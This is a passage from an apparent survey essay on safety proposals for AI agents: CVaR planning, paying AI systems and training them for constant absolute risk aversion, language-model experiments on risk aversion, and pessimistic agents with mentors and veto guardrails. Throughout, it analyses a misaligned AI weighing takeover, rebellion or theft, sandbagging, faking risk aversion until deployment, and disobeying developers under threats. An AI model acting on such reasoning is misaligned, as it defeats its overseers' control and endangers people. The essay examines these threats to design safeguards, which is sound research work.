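An agent that maximises CVaR may want to change its plan halfway through, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Take the earlier series of levers, each of which doubles the agent's pay with probability 0.9 and is otherwise fatal. The agent that maximised its average pay never stopped pulling. Suppose an agent starts with pay of 1, cares only about its final pay and plans for the worst half of cases. A plan to pull n levers (up to six) is worth

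2^n · (0.9^n − 0.5)/0.5

This is 5.0 for four levers, 5.8 for five and 4.0 for six, so the agent plans to stop after five. It has a 59% chance of surviving all five.

If the agent survives the fifth lever and then replans for the worst half of cases, one more pull multiplies the value of its position by 1.6. It pulls again, and does the same after every success, so its plan to stop doesn't protect it. To keep to the plan, it has to become more cautious each time it survives. Its α must fall from 0.5 to 0.24 after four levers and to 0.15 after five, when it refuses the next one.

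Another remedy is nested CVaR, which Shen and Dayan used for the mice. It applies the measure at every step, so the agent never changes its plan. This doesn't help with the levers, because each pull still multiplies the value by 1.6 and the agent plans from the outset to pull them all. Nested CVaR is far too cautious in other problems because, as Rigter notes, it compounds the risk at every step. If each of ten steps has a 10% chance of a mishap, an agent using nested CVaR with α = 0.1 plans for ten mishaps, which would happen once in ten billion runs. The worst 10% of runs contain about 2.8 mishaps on average.

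*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) identifies which measures of risk about an unknown environment allow ordinary step-by-step planning. A designer can plan this way for the worst or best case, or use a more complicated method that nests risk measures or tracks extra information.

### Dangers the prior leaves out

Planning for the worst share of cases does not correct a prior that overlooks a danger. As Godbout and Durand point out, the adversary can only multiply probabilities, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Very small probabilities are almost as much of a problem. Suppose an agent puts the chance of a trap at 0.1% when it is really 60%. With α = 0.2, the agent acts as if the chance were 0.5%, so it still pulls.

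Shen and Dayan suggest that risk-averse animals may do better where there are dangers they know nothing about. That could be true if their caution keeps them away from unfamiliar things in general, but CVaR has this effect only if the prior already gives unfamiliar things some chance of being dangerous. A designer would have to set α below 0.002 to make the overconfident agent refuse the lever. The agent would then also refuse every similar lever whose risk it correctly estimated at 0.1%.

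## Training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources

The safeguards in the last two cases make an agent careful about losses that it or its designer has taken into account. A more capable AI system might be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and it might then want to take a gamble that they would consider disastrous. If it owns nothing, it also has little to lose, like the assistant with one answer left.

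Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes that developers pay AI systems for their work and, subject to some vetting, let them spend the money as they like. Developers would also train the systems to have diminishing marginal utility in money, computing power and other resources, so that each extra unit matters less to them than the one before. A misaligned system would then prefer a likely, modest payment to a gamble on seizing power. Thornley and MacAskill see this as a failsafe to use alongside attempts to give AI systems good goals.

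### Why a small payment can be enough

Suppose a misaligned AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. If it is risk-neutral, meaning it maximises its expected resources, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to get it to cooperate.

Thornley and MacAskill recommend training for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), in which the utility of wealth w is 1 − exp(−αw). Wealth here includes the present value of future pay. Utility never exceeds 1, so a 50% chance of the universe is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, it cooperates as long as

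0.51 · (1 − exp(−αx)) > 0.5

This gives x > ln(51)/α. When α is 0.01, the threshold is $393.18, so a promise of $394 is enough. If the AI gives payment a probability p and successful rebellion a probability q, the threshold becomes

x = (1/α) · ln(p/(p − q))

The table shows the payment needed in a few cases, rounded up.

| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | α = 0.01 | α = 0.000001 |
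|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $394 | $3.94 million |
| 90% | 50% | $82 | $0.82 million |
| 90% | 10% | $12 | $0.12 million |
| 99.9% | 99% | $471 | $4.71 million |
| 99% | 99.9% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

For an AI that discounts future pay by 10% a year, $394 corresponds to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens, hundreds or thousands of times more, partly as a margin for error and partly because future AI systems may have interests that matter morally.

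An AI with α = 0.000001 is almost risk-neutral about everyday sums. It is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001. Its price of $3.94 million comes to about $1,000 a day, which a developer could afford if the AI did the work of a superintelligence. Developers therefore have a wide range of α to aim for, which helps because no current training method can set α precisely.

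### CARA compared with logarithmic utility

The Kelly bettor is also risk-averse about wealth, but their stake is proportional to it. On an even-money bet won with probability 0.6, they stake 20% of their wealth. On the same bet, a CARA agent stakes the amount s at which 0.6 · exp(−αs) equals 0.4 · exp(αs), so s is ln(1.5)/(2α). At α = 0.01 this is $20.27, whatever the agent's wealth.

| Wealth | CARA agent stakes | Logarithmic bettor stakes |
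|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 (everything) | $2 |
| $100 | $20.27 | $20 |
| $10,000 | $20.27 | $2,000 |
| $1 million | $20.27 | $200,000 |

A CARA agent with $20 or less stakes everything it has and is ruined 40% of the time. Ruin lowers its utility only to zero, whereas a logarithmic bettor's utility would fall to minus infinity. A CARA agent also risks ruin in the earlier series of pay-doubling levers. If it starts with $1 and cares only about its final wealth, it pulls eight levers, stops at $256 and has a 43% chance of surviving that long. Unlike the agent that planned for the worst half of cases, it keeps to its plan. CARA stops an agent with a decent income from gambling on a far larger one, but it does not protect a poor agent from ruin.

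Logarithmic utility is much less useful for that purpose because it has no upper limit. Suppose a failed rebellion or a broken promise would leave an AI with $1, and a successful rebellion would bring it $1,000 trillion. If rebellion has a 50% chance of success and there is a 51% chance that the promise is kept, an AI with logarithmic utility would have to be offered about $508 trillion to cooperate. If a failed rebellion and a broken promise would both leave it with nothing, both options would have an expected utility of minus infinity.

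Adding the same independent source of income or loss to every option never changes which option a CARA agent prefers, because it multiplies the average of exp(−αw) by the same factor for each option. Only risk neutrality shares this property. A CARA agent therefore doesn't become bolder as it gets richer, and its trainers can tell which gamble it should choose without knowing how much it thinks it owns. If it would refuse each of several independent gambles, it would also refuse all of them together. Thornley and MacAskill think this makes CARA stable under reflection, since an AI could not argue itself into gambling on the grounds that it, or its many copies, will face the same choice again.

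### Whether a cautious system would be useful

A sample question from a test of CARA shows how much money an agent with this attitude can give up. An AI with $70,000 must choose between two gambles. The first gains $28,000 with probability 86%, the second gains $890,000 with probability 78%, and both otherwise lose the whole $70,000. An agent with α = 0.01 chooses the first, giving up about $665,000 on average to make ruin 8 percentage points less likely, a tradeoff few companies would want made with their money.

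Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI needs to be cautious only about its own resources. Hedge funds employ traders who are risk-averse about their own wealth, and design bonuses that lead these traders to take more risk with the fund's money. Developers could do the same for an AI. A rich AI would not necessarily work less hard for an extra dollar, because utility in this sense describes choices between gambles, and an AI need not dislike effort as people do.

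Payment might make a misaligned AI more useful by discouraging sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Suppose that solving a safety problem would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want nearly 2% of the universe in return. For a CARA AI with α = 0.01, a payment x that it keeps if it does not win is worth 0.51 · (1 − exp(−0.01x)) in expected utility, which offsets the lost 0.01 once x reaches $1.99. Developers could pay for research this way, or give the AI some money and see whether it spends the money on concealed goals.

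The comparison with traders holds only if the AI's pay reflects the risks that matter to other people. An agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would lose nothing unless its pay depended on the outcome, and even then it would be deterred only if it realised that its belief might be wrong. The proposal addresses deliberate gambles for the AI's own gain but does little to prevent honest mistakes.

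### How developers might train it

Some training methods are already standard. Developers could describe the AI as risk-averse in its constitution, a document setting out how it should behave, or train it on texts that portray AI systems as risk-averse. They could also train it on hypothetical gambles, or add a "steering vector" to its internal states to make it more cautious.

The more ambitious methods use real money. In what Thornley and MacAskill call Resource Lottery Training, the AI might choose between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10. The developer rewards the choice that fits the target utility function, carries out the AI's choice and lets it spend the winnings. However, the AI learns little about risk from small prizes. At α = 0.01, the target agent values that gamble at $4.88, while a risk-neutral agent values it at $5, so both take it over the $4. Prizes of around $100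 would show the difference clearly, but at α = 0.000001 they would have to be around $1 million. An AI with the lower α would therefore be harder to train with real gambles, though it would behave more normally in everyday business.

Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning adds pay to ordinary training. It sets each payment so that the AI's utility rises by a fixed amount for every unit of reward. Ignoring discounting, the payment for reward r to an AI with wealth A is

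(1/α) · ln(1/(1 − βr · exp(αA)))

where β is the increase in utility per unit of reward. With α = 0.01, β = 0.1 and no initial wealth, the first unit of reward earns $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31. A tenth would require an infinite payment, so the developer has to cap the total reward or choose a smaller β. Total utility is then a straight-line function of total reward, and any policy with a higher expected reward also has a higher expected utility. The developer does not need to know what probabilities the AI assigns to anything.

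This also means the rewards cannot distinguish an AI with CARA preferences over money from one that wants only reward and ignores its pay. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an AI may learn a different goal than its trainers intended. A system that already had ambitious goals and understood its training could also fake risk aversion until its developers deployed it.

They are still cautiously optimistic, because risk aversion is easy to reward accurately and seems quick to learn. In an earlier experiment they cite, a single pass over 32 examples was enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. Risk aversion is also compatible with many different goals. For example, an AI that cares about paperclips can be safe to deal with if it cares about them in a way that makes it cautious about resources.

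A commenter on the forum version of *Risk-Averse AIs* finds it strange to expect that developers could make a superintelligence want paperclips cautiously but could not stop it from wanting paperclips at all. The proposal's target is broad, which partly answers the objection but does not show that current methods could reach that target in a superintelligence. One of the proposal's authors replies only that the chance of success is high enough to be worth pursuing, and is probably higher for weaker systems.

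### Experiments with language models

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) used utility theory to measure language models' attitudes to risk and then tried to change them. According to the paper's project page, instructions and examples in the prompt moved models in the intended direction, but the effect was unstable and weakened on new gambles. Only further training produced a stable change.

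The proposal depends on whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this on hypothetical choices. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with prizes of up to $100 and then offered it prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The model chose the safe "Cooperate" option about 2% of the time before training. This rose to about 70% after training on worked answers, 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% with a steering vector.

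This is a large effect for such simple training, but the AI still declines the safe option in three cases out of ten, which is too often for a failsafe. Zhang and colleagues call the remaining gap an open problem. The test is also far easier than the real situation, because the model is given the probabilities and gives up nothing by picking "Cooperate" in a written question.

An earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports that the training did not significantly reduce general knowledge, and that the caution partly carried over to computing time, lives saved and money for a user. The last two effects are not entirely desirable. The proposal requires an AI that is cautious about its own resources, and one equally cautious about saving lives might turn down a plan that would save far more of them on average.

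Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used a written constitution to teach a model CARA. One copy of the model acted as the teacher, with the constitution in its prompt. A second copy, without the constitution, answered open-ended questions about risky decisions and learned to respond as the teacher would. None of these questions listed options with stated probabilities, which is the format of Zhang and colleagues' test.

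The two Gemma models became nearly as cautious as their teachers on that test, while the two Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the format, for instance by embedding the decision in a longer document or having the model act through a tool, the best Qwen students chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on menus of gambles. But on the Gemma models, that direct training worked as well or better. Statements of character such as "I am risk-averse" were more effective than rules about what to do in particular situations.

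The training left general knowledge almost unchanged and had only modest effects on power-seeking. However, the larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question near the point where a CARA agent would be indifferent. All four models also showed a stronger preference for immediate reward. Dhoot and colleagues regard this preference as a side effect to investigate. It could complicate the proposal, because some of the payments would come years later.

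(*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a different kind of caution, applying CVaR to the reward a model's responses receive instead of to resources it might own.)

### Rebellion, theft and delay

The proposal's clearest limit, shown in the bottom row of the table of payments, is that an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid will rebel, whatever its developers offer. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but expect weaker systems to come first, including the same system earlier in its training. These weaker systems could not rule out that an apparent opportunity to take over was a test. Developers could pay them to reveal their goals and help align their successors, so the proposal would need to work only for a limited period.

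Too much risk aversion can also lead an AI to steal a small sum it is likely to keep instead of cooperating for a larger, less certain payment. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of keeping it. At a risk-aversion level of α = 0.01 it cooperates, but above about α = 0.07 it steals. Even at 0.01, it would steal any sum above about $70 on the same terms, whereas a risk-neutral AI would steal only sums above about $203. Making the promise of payment more credible largely removes this incentive. If the AI were 99% sure of being paid, it would steal only if it could take more than $394.

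Another objection is that risk aversion may only delay an attempted takeover until it is more likely to succeed. A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that developers might prefer AI systems that gamble early and fail, since a failed attempt would be much clearer evidence of misalignment than an AI's acceptance of a deal. The authors reply that a risk-neutral AI would attempt a takeover only if it had some real chance of success, perhaps more than 1%, and that a failed attempt might still look ambiguous. Paying an AI to reveal its goals would provide evidence without that danger. This seems the better policy if people would act on the evidence. If they instead retrained the model until it stopped accepting deals, they might select for one that hides its goals.

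Another commenter asks whether paying an AI to confess would encourage it to become misaligned for the money. The reply is that the payment would come first and be unconditional, and that the AI's spending would show what it wanted.

### Work that nobody can check yet

Safety research is hard to evaluate, so an AI paid for work that only looks good has little reason to do it well. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later, once people can judge the work. In the worst case they consider, doing the research properly would reduce the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50% to zero. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance of payment in five years, and discounts future payments by 10% a year, about $633 is enough to get it to do the research properly. Developers could also examine parts of the work in depth or have another AI criticise it.

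If the developer pays the AI only when people accept its plan, the AI has a reason to write whatever is most persuasive. A regular wage for following instructions, with a later bonus for work that proves sound, would give it a reason to be honest. But the bonus works only if the AI expects people to survive, recognise good work and keep their promise. A poor plan for aligning a superintelligence could be an irreversible error that leaves nobody to withhold the bonus.

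### Bribes and threats

If developers can buy an AI's cooperation cheaply, perhaps somebody else can too. Thornley and MacAskill argue that a rival would find it hard to outbid the developers, because the probability of payment matters more to a CARA AI than the amount. The AI would choose a 51% chance of $394 from its developers over a 50% chance of the whole universe from a stranger. The developers can also make their offers more credible by building a record of paying, whereas a stranger's offer might be a test.

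Threats are harder to deal with, because CARA utility has no lower limit. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. It applies the CARA formula, with α = 0.01, to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. Two thousand red paperclips would lower its utility by about 485 million, while no number of blue ones could raise it above 1. The AI would therefore give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. An adversary could influence it with a barely credible threat.

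Their discussion of catastrophes offers a partial answer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that 2,000 red paperclips will be made, which a successful rebellion would prevent. Rebelling cuts the risk to 10%. Cooperating leaves it at 20% but gives the AI a 51% chance of payment, which it could use to make 394 blue paperclips and offset some of the harm. The formula treats a catastrophe that is offset in this way as about 2% as bad as one that is not. Cooperating is therefore equivalent to a 9.998% risk, which the AI narrowly prefers to the 10% risk from rebelling.

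That answer fails if the adversary can also destroy whatever the AI would buy with its pay. A developer might then offer a bonus for reporting threats and send many fake threats as tests. This would help only if the AI no longer thought that refusing was even slightly more likely than giving in to bring about the harm, since at this scale a difference of one in a million would be enough to make it give in.

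The same sensitivity could make an AI disobey its own developers. If an instruction would make a very unlikely catastrophe 1,000 times more likely, the AI obeys only if it is more than 99.9% sure that it could still receive and spend its pay if the catastrophe happened. An AI that cared only about human welfare might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small chance of something worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare. They think CARA fits better with an AI that aims to follow instructions within set limits, for which disobedience would itself be the catastrophe.

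## Universal learning agents and pessimistic priors

The agents so far have considered a fairly short list of possibilities, such as whether the lever is good or a trap, or whether the developer will pay. A universal agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including ones whose rules change over time or depend on everything that has happened. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI gives every computable environment a positive prior probability, with more for those that a short program can describe, and maximises expected discounted reward. No real computer could run it exactly, but it is useful for theory because any problem it has is one that more computing power won't solve.

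### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are certain to become optimal eventually, whichever computable environment they are in. Let V*(h) be the highest expected discounted reward that any policy could achieve after a history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V(h) be what the agent's own policy achieves. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

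V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as the history grows

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if this gap, averaged over time, goes to zero, which allows mistakes as long as they become rare.

Both definitions evaluate the agent from its current situation, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there. This standard is much weaker than sublinear regret, but Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that meets it is still doomed.

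The proof needs the assumption, called No Heaven, that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the true environment. The agent may receive the maximum reward on some steps, but it cannot secure nearly maximal reward forever.

Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent keeps having the chance to pull a lever, but pulls it only 1,000 times in its whole life. A second environment, also computable, is identical except that the 1,001st pull brings a reward of 1 on every later step. The agent has to become optimal there too. But it sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never makes the 1,001st pull. In the second environment, its value stays below the 1 it could have had at every opportunity, and the gap never closes, which contradicts the definition. The agent must therefore pull the lever infinitely often, and the same argument covers any plan, of any length,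 that a program can carry out.

If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. When ε is 1%, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most about 0.7%. The theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. For weakly optimal agents, the situation must recur on a positive share of all steps.

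Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when its own destruction becomes inaccessible, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find a way to destroy itself. The word is too harsh for some cases. If each attempt were half as dangerous as the one before, starting from a 1% risk, the agent could keep trying forever with a total risk below 2%, and its destruction would still count as inaccessible.

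The theorem depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment, however contrived. A designer can avoid this result by ruling out worlds in which the 1,001st pull opens heaven, but that again relies on prior knowledge. The known asymptotically optimal agents, including the version of Thompson sampling for general environments, try everything even when the No Heaven assumption fails. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never know for sure.

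### A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring

The theorem does not apply to AIXI because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues show why with a small example. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 50% to the second action's reward never changing to 1, and a probability of 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to the change happening at step i. The agent's discount factor is 0.9.

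At step 0, the second action gives a reward with probability 0.25. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from never trying, so the agent should explore. If it tries at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that the action will never give one rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent gives up for good and would miss any rewards that started at step 1,000.

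Here, giving up can lose the agent half a point on every later step, like abandoning a good bandit arm. But if the second action might be fatal, giving up could save the agent. Whether a Bayes-optimal agent gives up at a sensible point depends entirely on its prior.

### Dogmatic priors

A universal prior rules nothing out, so one might expect experience to correct it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this fails for agents. They start from any universal prior and any computable policy, which may be as silly as one likes. They then construct an environment that behaves just as the original prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after any deviation. The new prior is

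½ × (this environment) + ε/2 × (the original prior)

The prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability. As long as the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε. Deviating has value 0 under the first part and at most 1 under the second, so its overall value is at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore keeps following the policy as long as the policy's expected value is more than ε.

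If ε is 0.01, an agent that expects a reward of only 0.02 per step rejects every deviation, even one that would actually give a reward of 1 per step forever. In a task that rewards predicting the next bit of a sequence correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

The policy could be "do nothing", in which case the prior paralyses the agent, but it could equally be "pull every lever you find", which would make the agent reckless. A prior can also cause recklessness more directly, by giving most of its weight to a world in which a particular untried action leads to heaven.

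Bad priors do much less harm to a system that only predicts than to an agent. A predictor receives the same data whatever it believes, and changing its universal prior adds at most a constant number of errors. An agent's data, however, depend on its actions, and a dogmatic agent never takes the action that would prove it wrong. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to a different way of defining the set of environments, so the problem is not specific to the original definition.

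According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), adding exploration such as Thompson sampling alleviates the problem of dogmatic priors. It does, but the destruction theorem covers Thompson sampling too, so this standard remedy can destroy the agent in an environment with traps.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, turn the fear of hell into a safeguard. Their agent has a mentor who can choose an action on its behalf. It starts with a prior over a large set of world-models and another over models of the mentor's behaviour. At every step it does the following:

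1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a level β, such as 95%.
2. It works out the expected reward of each policy in each of these models and keeps the lowest figure for each policy. The policy with the highest of these worst-case values is its candidate.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its posteriors and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
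4. If the result beats the candidate's worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, it asks the mentor to choose the action. Otherwise it follows the candidate policy.

In the lever example, the lever has a 10% chance of being a trap and gives a reward of 1 per step if it is good, while the safe option is worth 0.5. At β = 95%, the agent must include the trap among the models it considers, so pulling has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent prefers the safe option. If the chance of a trap were 4%, the good-lever model alone would have a probability above 95%, and the agent would pull. A CVaR-maximising agent gives a trap more weight as it becomes more probable, whereas this agent either ignores the trap or treats it as certain.

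Suppose the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, and the agent gives the mentor a 50% chance of pulling the lever. With a 10% chance of a trap, the agent asks only if it draws a good lever (90%), a mentor who pulls (50%) and a margin below 0.5 (25%), so at first it asks on about 11% of steps. If the mentor pulls the lever and it gives a reward, the agent learns that the lever is good without having risked pulling it on its own judgement.

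Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero. These results require the agent's models to include the true world and the true mentor. They also require real rewards to stay above some small positive amount, so the agent can predict a reward of zero but never observes one.

### Respecting precedent

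The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For an event E, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The constant c relates it to the prior probability of a "warning" model, which is identical to the true model until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The dogmatic prior is built the same way. Until E happens, both models fit the evidence equally well, so their relative probability stays the same. If β is high enough, the warning model is always in the agent's set of plausible models. An action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses a different action. If every action has a worst-case value of 0, it asks the mentor.

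The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it in advance. The set of models only has to be rich enough to include the warning. If we can trust the mentor not to cause a catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause it either.

"Sufficiently" can mean a β extremely close to 1. Suppose the prior halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its description, and E takes 10 extra bits to describe, so c is about 1/1,000. If w is one half, a 95% guarantee requires β to be about 99.998%. At 20 bits, it requires 99.999998%. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period of actions chosen by the mentor can make w large in practice. Such a period does not increase c, because nothing the agent observes before E distinguishes the warning from the truth. A catastrophe such as people losing control of an AI might take far more than 20 bits to describe.

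The agent also leaves every unprecedented event to the mentor, whether it is a disaster or the first use of a new medical treatment. Once an event has happened, even through the mentor's mistake, the theorem no longer applies to it. The agent is practical to run only with very simple sets of models, and the results give no limit on how long it takes to reach the mentor's level.

It is less clear how much better than its mentor a pessimistic agent can become. In one example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. For any β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, so it does more than imitate. For complex tasks, Cohen and Hutter argue only informally that people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could use them. This argument seems plausible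 for tasks such as scheduling or diagnosis, where a better decision can be a new combination of ordinary actions, but it is weaker for research, where progress often means doing something for the first time.

### Exploring only through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent of their own, called Mentee, which leaves all deliberate exploration to a mentor. Mentee calculates how much it expects to learn, about both the world and the mentor, if the mentor takes over for the next m steps. This expected information gain is the average amount by which its posterior would change. The probability of deferring is a weighted sum over bursts of every length:

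sum over m, and over k from 0 to m − 1, of 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, η · G(m, k)/m)

G(m, k) is the gain that Mentee expected k steps ago from a burst of m steps, and η sets how readily Mentee explores. Including gains expected at earlier steps makes the mentor more likely to complete a burst once it would be informative. The weights add up to 1, so the sum is always a valid probability.

Mentee's prior has finite entropy, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If its probability of deferring to the mentor stayed above some positive level, it would gain infinite information, so that probability has to fall to zero. By then Mentee predicts the results of the mentor's policy correctly, and it would switch to that policy if it were better than its own. In the long run, Mentee therefore does at least as well as the mentor.

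The test was a grid of 100 squares. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 on every later step. Dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and each of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

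The mentor in this test was ideal because it knew every danger but had no knowledge of reward. The main results also come from one randomly generated grid, though several others gave similar results. A more serious limitation is that Mentee maximises expected reward whenever it does not defer. Like the Bayes-adaptive agent, it would pull a lever that has a 10% chance of being a trap. This would not count as exploration for Mentee, but the trap is just as permanent. Cohen and colleagues accept that a mistaken generalisation could destroy the agent while it is exploiting, a failure the pessimistic agent is designed to prevent.

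### A Bayesian oracle that can veto actions

A designer can also put the pessimism in a separate system that vetoes another agent's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this method to consulting a committee in which one member has the right theory, but nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that member, so the method uses the highest risk estimate on the committee, which is guaranteed not to understate the risk. Because some theories fit the evidence much better than others, the method considers only the plausible ones, and the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

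Their rule ranks the theories by posterior probability. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose four theories have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%. At α = 0.1, only the first two are plausible, since 30 is a third of 90 but 9 is only 9.1% of 99. At α = 0.05, the third is also plausible. The guardrail rejects an action if the probability of harm under any plausible theory is above a chosen threshold. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always plausible.

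Bengio and colleagues tested this on a ten-armed bandit that explodes if a reward is too high, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, which led to few deaths and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and deaths were frequent. Values of α in between did about as well as averaging the probability of harm over all theories.

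The threshold matters as much as the guardrail. With a threshold of 10%, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, 93% of agents would die within 25 steps. Keeping the total risk over 25 steps below 5% would require a threshold of about 0.2%.

The paper lists overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. These theories are another form of dogmatic prior, and the suggested remedy is again a mentor who demonstrates that the actions are safe.

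Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, consider whether such a predictor might itself become dangerous. They propose training it to approximate the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset that separates the fact that someone made a claim from the claim itself. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the risk of harm too much.

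To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way over many questions. Before training starts, some share of the predictors at each level of training error is dangerous in this way. The paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the largest of these shares times the most by which training can multiply it. If the largest share were one in a billion and the multiplier 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small but do not measure them, so for now the result is a reason for optimism and not an estimate of risk. The bound also excludes honest mistakes, such as when a perfectly honest predictor doesn't warn that a lever is a trap because the data don't reveal it.

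### Whether pessimism survives a large set of models

A larger set of models protects a pessimistic agent against more kinds of disaster, but it can make an ordinary Bayesian imitator less safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines a common way of restraining language models, which is to penalise them for behaving differently from a base model that imitates people. The penalty is high when the agent does something to which the base model assigns a very low probability.

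An open-minded imitator cannot rule out that people would do almost any simple thing in a new situation, because it has never seen what they do there. Maximising reward by any available means is simple to describe. An agent penalised for departing from the imitator could therefore behave normally until something simple but unprecedented happens, then pursue reward by any means, and incur only a small penalty. The bound on this penalty does not depend on the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with such a penalty, the agent exploited its base model's failure to rule out simple behaviour. They call the result bad but not catastrophic.

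"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" proposes replacing the principle in its title with "don't do anything I mightn't do". An imitator of this kind asks for help when it is uncertain, which in theory solves the problem of treating ignorance about a new situation as permission to act. But an agent in unfamiliar surroundings could end up asking about nearly everything.

The theorems about pessimism therefore still hold for a large set of models. In practice, though, a larger set spreads the prior more thinly, so β has to be closer to 1 for the agent to keep considering a given warning, and the agent then takes more false warnings seriously too. The agent eventually asks questions only rarely, but nobody has shown that this would happen soon enough for a capable agent in a complicated environment. The exact methods are intractable, and Cohen and colleagues say they lack the tools to test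 their proposal.

### Who chooses the prior

A universal prior favours environments with short programs, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to find a natural choice by rating languages according to how easily they can simulate one another. It failed because the ratings do not converge. Another idea is to accept only languages that can easily simulate a standard language and be easily simulated by it. This still requires choosing the standard language. It may not exclude much either, since a dogmatic language with ε = 0.01 needs at most 7 extra bits to simulate the original.

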